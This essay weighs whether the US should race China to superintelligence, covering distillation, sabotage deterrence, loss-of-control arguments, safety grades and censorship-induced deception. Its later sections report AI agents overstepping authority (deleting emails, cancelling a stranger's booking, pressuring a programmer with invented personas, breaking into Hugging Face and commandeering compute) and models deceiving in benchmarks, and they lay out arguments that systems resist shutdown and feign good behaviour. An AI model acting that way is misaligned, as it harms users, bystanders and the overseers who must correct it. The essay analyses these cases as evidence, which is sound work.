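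Copying explains most of the difference. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that this shortens their lag by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch observes. The evidence for that estimate is thin, though, and ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is larger, because Chinese companies can also buy training data for much less a few months later, read published research and use efficiency tricks that American companies have already tested.

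American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning from customers, which makes distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cuts the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the new barriers. Hiding the reasoning protects AI that writes software less, because customers can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a competitor can train on that record.

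Theft could shorten the lead much more abruptly. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, known as its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that China could wipe out much or all of the American research lead overnight by stealing weights, because the companies are not on course to withstand a determined state. Aschenbrenner has the same fear. But a thief still needs computers to run the stolen model, and Parrack thinks the real American advantage is in computers, where he puts it at about nine to one.

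Other estimates of America's lead in computing power differ because they compare different things. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, while Alexander used a ratio of ten to one in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Parrack estimates that a single leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also calls computing power the most important ingredient and argues that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage.

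Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he would let American companies slow down only by the length of their lead, which may be well under a year. ChinaTalk argues that they have more room to slow down, because Chinese companies learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This dependence also makes it hard to widen the lead, since each better model an American company sells gives its competitors a better one to copy.

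A one-month lead today separates two rather similar models, but in a fast takeoff it could separate human-level AI from superintelligence. The gap between developers could therefore become decisive even if it is small now.

### After the finish

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks people who want to race what the winner would do with its lead. Suppose that the United States builds human-level AI, shows it off, and has a year before China catches up. The Chinese government now knows that it can be done and starts an emergency programme. The Americans could hack that programme, seek permission to bomb it, sell Beijing the technology, or do nothing and enjoy 10% growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern suspects that governments would choose the easiest option, which is to do nothing.

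The United States was in a similar position from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, as the only country with atomic bombs. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow at once. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, and to share peaceful uses of AI with countries that comply, as it did with nuclear technology. But the Soviet Union and China both had nuclear weapons before the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. The treaty mostly restrained countries that were not America's main rivals, so it is a poor guide to stopping China. A similar deal on AI would again mostly restrict those countries, and Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, worries that they will have little say in the rules.

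Who finishes first matters less if the winner does not stop the loser from building superintelligence too. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI policy, argues that the choice is usually between the United States having superintelligence alone for a while and both countries getting it soon after each other, rather than between an American superintelligence and a Chinese one. The American who values a Chinese victory at 0.2 would accept a 29% relative fall in the chance of keeping control to raise America's odds of finishing first from 0.5 to 0.8. But if the loser always catches up, and this American values finishing first at 0.75 and finishing second at 0.65, the same improvement in the odds justifies a relative fall of only about 4%.

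Those values depend on how well the world would do if several rivals each controlled a superintelligence. Parrack is fairly relaxed about this because, even if Chinese AI were as good as American AI, the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China and set several defenders against each Chinese attacker. This advantage would help less if attacking is much easier than defending. Aschenbrenner expects new weapons, such as engineered diseases that spread silently, to upset deterrence repeatedly, and he fears that North Korea or terrorists could steal the systems that design them. A balance between governments would also not protect people whose own government uses its superintelligence against them.

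Some people in China fear an American monopoly more than this kind of balance. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that most comments on Chinese technology forums supported him. Liu proposes making the best AI open and cheap for everyone. That would prevent a monopoly, but it would also make the best AI available to anyone who wanted to design a disease.

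### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that if finishing first would bring dominance, which the sceptics doubt, a race would be most dangerous for the same reasons that make it attractive.

A government that expected its rival to disarm it would have a strong reason to attack first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war to begin. Bauschard mentions a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were close to success.

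The paper describes three ways in which an American project might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the Americans would have no need to hurry. The Americans might keep the project secret, though that is unlikely with data centres of that size. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

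If Chinese agents can steal the research, as Soviet agents stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American lead disappears. The Americans could try to prevent this by locking everything away in a few guarded sites, but China would then lose its hope of keeping up and have more reason to attack. Those few sites would also be easier to destroy in a single strike.

Even a project that survived all this would have to keep control of a system able to defeat every army in the world. The winning country's citizens would then have to worry about whoever gave the system its orders. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. One safeguard would be for the system to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But someone has to decide which principles it puts above its operators' instructions, and a secret crash programme leaves no time for the public to take part in that decision.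 Leaders in Beijing would face a similar threat from whoever ran a Chinese project.

This argument works best against people who believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Someone who only wants the United States to have better chips and drones can accept all of it, and Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a general technological lead does not require a race to superintelligence. The danger of war also depends on what Beijing believes. If Rapley is right that China is running a marathon, China is less likely to attack, but it is also less likely to be sprinting toward superintelligence, as Americans who say they have to beat it assume.

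### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to maintain stability. They call their policy "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to get superintelligence for itself alone, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model and, if those fail, bomb data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try. The three think the United States and China are already more or less in this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

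The main objection to sabotage is that nobody would know when to strike. Cold War deterrence threatened punishment after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government would have to guess at the state of research inside a building. A company training its next commercial model may use the same chips and staff as one racing to build superintelligence. A government that acts too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to act, especially in a fast takeoff. Sabotage may also only delay the rival, since engineers can repair a data centre and restart training from a saved copy.

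Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about telling dangerous projects apart from ordinary ones. They expect superintelligence to require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and they would use this to check compliance with a treaty rather than to choose targets. They admit that checking would become harder if companies could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. Either change would also make sabotage harder.

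Some of the targets could be in countries that are not racing. NDTV reports that Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A government there could therefore face sabotage on its own territory over a project it does not control.

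## When the builder cannot control the system

A government that hopes to dominate its rivals with a superintelligence has to control it first, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could. They call superintelligence a suicide button and not a genie in a lamp because they think its builder would never get to direct it. In *Aligned to whom?* they advise world leaders to decide whether to rush ahead before asking whose values a superintelligence should serve. They call the question about values a trap for now, because it encourages people to think of superintelligence as a prize that governments should race to win.

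Their answer is that a superintelligence could work out what all living people would want if those people knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and then act where those wishes agree. Even so, they would drop this answer rather than let arguments about it delay a ban.

### The argument for a deadly button

The fullest version of this argument is *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. It starts from how developers make modern AI. They run an automatic process that adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and they can check the behaviour but not the goal behind it. Evolution shaped humans in a similar way to pass on their genes, but humans ended up liking sugar and fat, which led them to nourishing food when food was scarce and now leads them to junk food.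 MIRI expects a superintelligence to acquire similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, which would look right in training and go wrong once the system had new options.

Correcting the system afterwards would be hard because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to resist. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hatred. Similarly, a system is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so switching it off or retraining it would make it less likely to succeed. It also does better by behaving well until it is strong enough to win. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, which amounts to about two hundred years of thought every week.

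If all this is right, the builder's politics would not affect the outcome. A dictator who wants to rule the world and a president who wants to free it would both use training methods that fail to give the system their goals, and neither could correct it afterward. MIRI doesn't claim to know what goals the system would have instead, but argues that most goals require energy and materials that people need to stay alive. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

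The argument applies equally in Beijing and Washington. MIRI also thinks restrictions in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, so a ban would need the cooperation of many governments that aren't racing.

### Do today's systems stay within their instructions?

AI agents often do more than their users asked, which they would not do if training reliably gave them the goals their developers intended. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails to delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The researchers built 286 tasks that an agent could complete without overstepping its authority, and ran each with four models in several set-ups. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the set-up. More reasoning hardly changed the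 average rate. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

These percentages don't show how often agents overstep in normal use, because the researchers based the tasks on cases in which agents had already done so. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents involving systems in commercial use in more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted publicly, according to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can do*. The total has since levelled off, but serious incidents rose from 1.9 to 14.1 a month. People probably post conversations in which something odd happened, so these figures don't show the rate in normal use either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 failures and finds that in 261 of them the agent did more than its user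 thought they had delegated.

Some of the harm falls on bystanders. ITWeb describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place and could not undo the cancellation.

More serious cases have come from tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. One of them invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The institute had switched off some safety filters for the test, and contained the incident within about an hour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month also took control of a large part of OpenAI's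 own computers. His description gave Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* its title. People regained control, and OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.

The public record is also incomplete. In September OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that hardly anyone had edited for a decade.

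This evidence supports MIRI's claim that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. It is much weaker evidence that the systems have long-term goals of their own or would resist correction. OpenAI says the Hugging Face agents were trying to solve the test it had set them. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents overstepped only when the forbidden option was on the list of actions they were given, and a competitive objective drove them to take it. An agent with a hidden goal would presumably have looked for such options.

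The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's reports more pessimistically. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he argues that models that get around restrictions to finish a task already show an early form of the classic danger. He thinks a system can become dangerous without any ambition of its own, because an ordinary task can give it enough reason to remove whatever is in its way. The incidents can't show whether he is right, because no current system is strong enough to take over, so nobody has seen what one would do if it could.

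### Why some expect alignment to succeed

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect extra time for safety work to help a lot, but neither thinks the problem will solve itself. A contributor to *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* calls "alignment by default" a minority opinion and adds that nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Estimates of the risk range from Hubinger's "above 10%" and the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model to MIRI's figure of over 90%. In 2023 Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90%, and three more years of research haven't narrowed it much.

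Optimists expect developers to learn from mistakes while AI is still weak enough for those mistakes to be survivable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for some staff. If AI improves gradually, developers can repeat this process many times before any system becomes superhuman, and use each generation to help check the next.

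MIRI replies that this fails at the most important step, because tests in which a system has no chance to take over reveal little about what it would do if it had one. Similarly, a bank can't learn whether a clerk would empty the vault by watching him count coins in front of a camera. If a system takes over at its first real chance, there may be no later opportunity to correct the mistake.

This reply is strong, but it doesn't fully establish MIRI's conclusion. Engineers always test things in conditions that differ from real use, and they still learn a lot from crash tests because cars don't change their behavior to pass them. The difference between test and use becomes fatal if the system is already hiding something. MIRI points to a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which a model hid secret instructions from its evaluators, but the researchers had put those instructions there themselves. If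 developers can keep hidden goals from forming in weaker systems, and changes between generations are small, there may be no hidden goals to emerge later. In a fast takeoff, the changes would be large and developers would have little time to check for hidden goals.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, doubts that successful alignment would make the world safe. He argues that the danger comes from the power a superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. A careful company might teach its system to refuse to design a plague, but an army or a cult could use the same techniques to build a system that complies. He also thinks that alignment work speeds up the AI race by making AI easier to sell. The training method that made ChatGPT polite was meant as safety research, and it helped create one of the most successful consumer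 products in history.

If Nielsen is right, there can be a one-button case even when every builder controls its own system. Once superintelligence has spread widely enough, the first builder's good intentions may matter little. The first builder could prevent that spread by stopping everyone else, and then its intentions would matter a great deal.

### When some of the builder's values get through

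The builder's identity makes no difference only if training fails to pass on any of the builder's values. Training might instead pass on some and lose others. Today's chatbots have clearly picked up at least good manners from their developers. Depending on who trained it, a system that escaped control might keep a rule against killing people or loyalty to a ruling party.

The formula for the value of a race counted every loss of control as 0. Suppose instead that the world is worth F_A after the preferred builder loses control and F_B after the rival does. If both run the same risk p, the preferred builder's finishing first rather than the rival's is worth:

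(1 − p) × (V_A − V_B) + p × (F_A − F_B)

For someone who puts p at 0.9, V_A at 1 and V_B at 0.2, the builder's identity is worth only 0.08 if every failure is worth 0. If F_A is instead 0.2 and F_B is 0.05, it is worth about 0.22, and most of that comes from worlds that nobody controls. So the builder can matter even to someone who is nearly sure of failure. This is still a poor reason to race, because the preferred builder's attempt is worth 0.28 on these numbers, far less than the 0.7 used in the earlier examples for a world without superintelligence.

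MIRI would put F_A and F_B close to 0, because it expects half-learned values to stop leading to good outcomes once a superintelligence acts on them, much as the human appetite for sugar stopped leading people to healthy food once modern production made sugar plentiful. F_A and F_B could also fall below 0, because a system that had absorbed a government's hatred of its enemies but none of its restraint might do worse things than one that was indifferent to people.

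In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests that several countries could jointly write an AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. He thinks this would reduce the chance of an AI entirely loyal to one head of state. Countries with no hope of building a superintelligence themselves may have no other way to influence what the system values. Joint writing helps only if training gets the AI to adopt at least part of what the document says.

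### Racing to the precipice

Builders also affect how likely they are to lose control, and a race pushes them to take more risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this with a few assumptions:

- Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
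- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In the earlier notation, 1 − e is V_B.

Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win but makes winning less likely to be worthwhile. Each team therefore cuts safety until the harm from another small cut would equal the benefit. If no team knows its own ability or any other team's, they all choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), where µ is the importance of ability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If the result is more than 1, they choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with µ, because ability then matters more to who wins and skimping on precautions helps less.

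The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas when µ is 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in ability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

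The race is usually more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know how it compares is careful, because taking risks might ruin a victory it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by gambling. When every team's ability is public, a leader that sees a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. But if enmity is low and ability matters little to who wins, making abilities public is safer than having each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because the winner is then unlikely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

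This complicates the case for having the United States and China inspect each other's projects. Inspections could build the trust needed for a deal, but they would also show each side how close the other is to superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues recognise this conflict and warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Inspections probably help if they come with an agreement to hold back, but could do harm without one.

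The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If MIRI is right, no team could get s much above 0 with present methods, and a slow builder would be almost as certain to fail as a reckless one. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race* objects that teams will need some safety to be effective in the real world. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) provides some evidence for this. No bank has suffered such an incident, but one source said the Hugging Face attack had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. However, customers can reject a system only for failures they see, so one that behaved well until it could take over would still sell easily.

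Builders in a race may also give AI more physical power. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines governments turning car factories over to robots directed by superintelligences. Whoever did this first would gain enormous economic and military advantages, which would create great pressure to do it, and he expects this would usually end in an AI takeover. People could still unplug a misaligned system in a data centre, but stopping one that already ran the factories would be much harder.

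### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The model gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a country well ahead has room to be careful. Suppose everyone's ability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ, with safety level s. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The two options are equally good for the second team when s = Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety to that level without tempting the second team to overtake it.

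With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 40%. Halving the enmity has the same effect, so a leader can gain time for safety by making its victory less frightening to the loser. Chip restrictions might lengthen the American lead but make Beijing more hostile, and in this model the two effects would work against each other.

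In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it. Real leaders can use theirs to win customers or build weapons. In July 2023, some months after ChatGPT put it ahead, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control a superintelligence and said existing methods would not be enough. MIRI recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations, and that Leike accused the company of badly under-resourcing the work.

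OpenAI's pause in 2026 is a better example, and Mowshowitz praises the company for it. But the pause covered only internal access to one model, a much smaller sacrifice than the six-month halt Aschenbrenner has in mind. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the pause, it also linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times says AI companies routinely call for a slowdown and never seem to follow through. That is a little unfair given the pause, but the pause doesn't show that a government would give up months of a lead it believed its survival depended on.

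A Chinese official would also have trouble telling whether the United States was using its lead for safety or for weapons, since both kinds of work happen in secret. And the lead may be too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slows down as well. MIRI thinks the safety work could take several generations of researchers.

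## Whether one country would be likelier to lose control

Even if losing control of a superintelligence would be equally bad whoever built it, one country could be more likely to lose control than another. In that case, someone who would trust Washington and Beijing equally with a controlled superintelligence would still want the more careful country to finish first.

How much that matters depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the risk of losing control is 10% for an American builder and 15% for a Chinese one. If racing raises America's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, the chance that somebody stays in control rises from 87.5% to 89%. But if racing also adds more than 1.5 percentage points to both countries' risks, it makes losing control more likely overall. With a Chinese risk of 30%, racing would have to add more than 6 points to have that effect.

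Nobody can observe these risks directly, so people compare the two countries by things they can see, such as companies' safety plans and the behaviour of today's models.

### Safety plans and grades

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the index twice a year. According to Fortune (2025), the reviewers for the previous edition used public documents and survey answers from five of the eight companies they graded. The table combines Fortune's ranking with the newer results in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

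| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Top three, C+ or C | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Top three, C+ or C | 2nd, C |
| Google DeepMind | US | Top three, C+ or C | 3rd, C |
| Meta | US | 6th, D range | 4th |
| Z.ai | China | 5th, D range | 5th or 6th |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 8th, D range | 5th or 6th |
| xAI | US | 4th, D range | 7th, F |
| DeepSeek | China | 7th, D range | 8th or 9th, F |
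| Mistral | France | Not graded | 8th or 9th, F |

American companies took the first three places both times. Those three are also among the companies most likely to build a superintelligence first, so the grades favour the United States more than a national average would. But two Chinese companies now rank above Elon Musk's xAI, and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

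Even the leaders did poorly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The gap was smaller still on plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, no company got better than a D for existential safety. Five of the eight companies failed, and at least two of those were American, since only three of the eight were Chinese.

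The companies also got separate grades, from C+ down to F, for their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their AI becomes more dangerous. A company that writes little down gets a poor grade even if its engineers are careful, and a company with a good framework can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Axios reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt the value of American frameworks for this reason.

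The United States also has far more people who work on loss of control. Groups such as METR test what AI agents can do by themselves, MIRI argues for a ban, and employees of leading companies have resigned in protest. Most of these have no obvious Chinese counterpart, and "AI safety" in China often means stopping chatbots from inventing facts or saying something politically unacceptable. But Chinese research on the larger dangers has grown. Concordia AI, which tracks the field, counted nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before May 2024. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, described a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory study of about 20 Chinese and Western models. The researchers shared their Western colleagues' concerns and got similar results, including early signs of deception and self-replication.

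### Government tests of Chinese models

Chinese companies fare worse in American government tests. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far easier to jailbreak, meaning that users could get around their safeguards with prompts. They were also far easier to hijack, meaning that a stranger could take over an agent by planting instructions.

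Newer Chinese models have weaknesses too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", and CAISI found that the safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI also reported that when it and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

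Most of this concerns misuse, and whether a model will help criminals doesn't establish whether its builder can control it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Hijacking is more relevant to loss of control, because a builder whose agents take orders from strangers has already lost some control.

CAISI also has a stake in the comparison. It describes itself as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and its 2025 report called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). That doesn't make the results wrong, but it's a reason to want other evaluators to repeat them.

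The Chinese state also tests models. In July 2025 CAICT, a government research institute, released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three and medium for nine. The other two presumably did worse. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has found serious risks in some of its tests but usually hides which models had them. The Chinese government may therefore know more about the dangers of Chinese models than foreigners can learn from its reports.

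### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects or misstate facts about them. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party claims four times as often as American models did. Some people fear that this training rewards lying, and that a model trained to lie about Tiananmen Square might later be better at hiding its own goals.

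There is good evidence that censored models give false answers despite having the correct information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally correct ones, so they must have had the information. The researchers had picked the questions from 960 candidates because Qwen3 did especially badly on them, so the results don't show how often it gives such false answers in general.

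The models were poor at concealing the information they had. When the researchers asked them to judge their own answers, they identified the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. They also became more truthful after the researchers showed them truthful answers to unrelated questions or trained them to be honest about other subjects. None of these methods removed the falsehoods completely.

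The fear is also justified only if dishonesty spreads from politics to other subjects, and some experiments show that it can. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained models on flawed examples and then tested whether they contradicted their own beliefs. One model recognised in its reasoning that an advertising practice was unethical, and then endorsed it in its answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later version of the Shanghai laboratory's study, found substantial dishonesty even when flawed examples made up only 1% to 5% of the training data. But those examples came from mathematics, programming and medicine. Censorship teaches a model to treat a few subjects differently from everything else, so any dishonesty it causes may spread less.

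If censorship made models deceptive in general, Chinese models should do worse on tests unrelated to Chinese politics. Recent tests show no clear pattern of this. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game for several AI agents, GLM-5.2 was deceptive in 78% of its 49 runs, while three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were deceptive in 90%, 49% and 6% of theirs. The gap between the highest and lowest OpenAI rates was larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and any of the three.

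Other tests are just as mixed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which gives agents ordinary tasks under pressure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often, while GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rarely did. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 FlashX made up return numbers for an Amazon order after its real attempts had failed. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 helped users deceive others most often, in 99% of cases, but Gemini-3.5-Flash misled its own users most often, in 91%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 4% on both measures.

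Models that face the same censorship rules can also differ widely in how often they deceive. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 deceived in 52% to 64% of its responses, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seldom did. Rankings also depend on the test. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models, and some that were relatively honest under neutral conditions became more deceptive than their competitors when they had an incentive to deceive.

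All these tests measure how often models deceive, but the original fear is about how well they do it. LieCraft, a game in which models with hidden roles try to fool each other, comes closer to measuring skill. Claude 3.7 did best, GPT-4o came second, and Qwen 2.5, the best Chinese model, came third. Those models are old, and differences in general ability may explain the ranking. A fairer test would be to train two copies of the same model, censor only one, and compare how well they deceive on subjects unrelated to the censored ones.

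### Who could raise the alarm

If a builder starts to lose control, somebody has to notice and tell people who can act. This is easier in the United States. Jacob Coxon could warn the public after leaving Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger could do so while still working there. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes California and New York legislation that forbids large AI companies from retaliating against employees who report violations of their safety policies. Reporters and courts can also expose what a company would rather keep quiet.

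A worried engineer in China would have to persuade a superior in private. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he warned colleagues about the disease later named Covid-19. An engineer who posted about a misbehaving AI might be reprimanded too, especially if the government considered the project vital.

Some people reply that leading AI companies publish little, whatever country they are in. OpenAI's silence about its agents' posts on a German wiki supports this, but independent researchers found the posts anyway and the press reported them. The companies also differ in how much they disclose, with grades for information sharing in the winter 2025 index ranging from A− to D−.

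Chinese companies are more open in one important way, because many of them publish their models' weights. Casademunt and colleagues could examine Qwen3's internal activity and retrain the model, which outsiders can't do with a closed American model. Governments in third countries can also test Chinese models on their own computers without permission. Such testing matters to them because people are using these models. Digital Watch reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and autumn 2025.

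Publishing weights also makes a dangerous model harder to stop, because the builder can't switch off every copy once thousands of people have them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open model at its release. The problem would grow if Chinese companies kept publishing their best models as they approached superintelligence.

### Who would stop

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, thinks those leaders would be ready to stop a dangerous AI because they fear losing power. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he cited a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of cybersecurity, said that China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. According to Shih, the Party fears that somebody, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. He expects the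 Party to place teams with authority to stop the system in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a team, because every major Chinese internet company does.

Some people argue that anyone who mainly fears losing control should prefer a Chinese lead. They say the Party would see a superintelligence as a rival and try to stop it out of self-interest, even if it cared nothing for the rest of humanity. They add that Beijing has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips since Washington allowed their sale, which a government that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to do. But Beijing may have refused the chips because it cares more about building up its own chip industry.

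This argument depends on the Party recognising the danger in time. Shih's example of a reason to shut an AI down is a sudden flood of material about Falun Gong, a religious movement the Party has banned. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could take control would not produce such material. The Party might even find such a system very useful if it never criticised the leadership and reported everyone who did.

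Bad news might also fail to reach anyone with the authority to act. Officials who report a problem risk being blamed for it, so they may prefer a superficial fix, particularly if their superiors want to beat the Americans. People who make this objection often mention Chernobyl. Shih himself says that some Chinese officials rise because Xi trusts them rather than because they are competent. His example is He Lifeng, a vice-premier whom he blames for a huge property bubble in Tianjin, although he thinks much better of Ding.

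Chinese leaders do not always try to slow technology down. Patel pointed out that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its model and Xi called for faster technological progress. Shih agreed that the government would invest heavily in AI, but he thinks it also wants a way to stop the technology.

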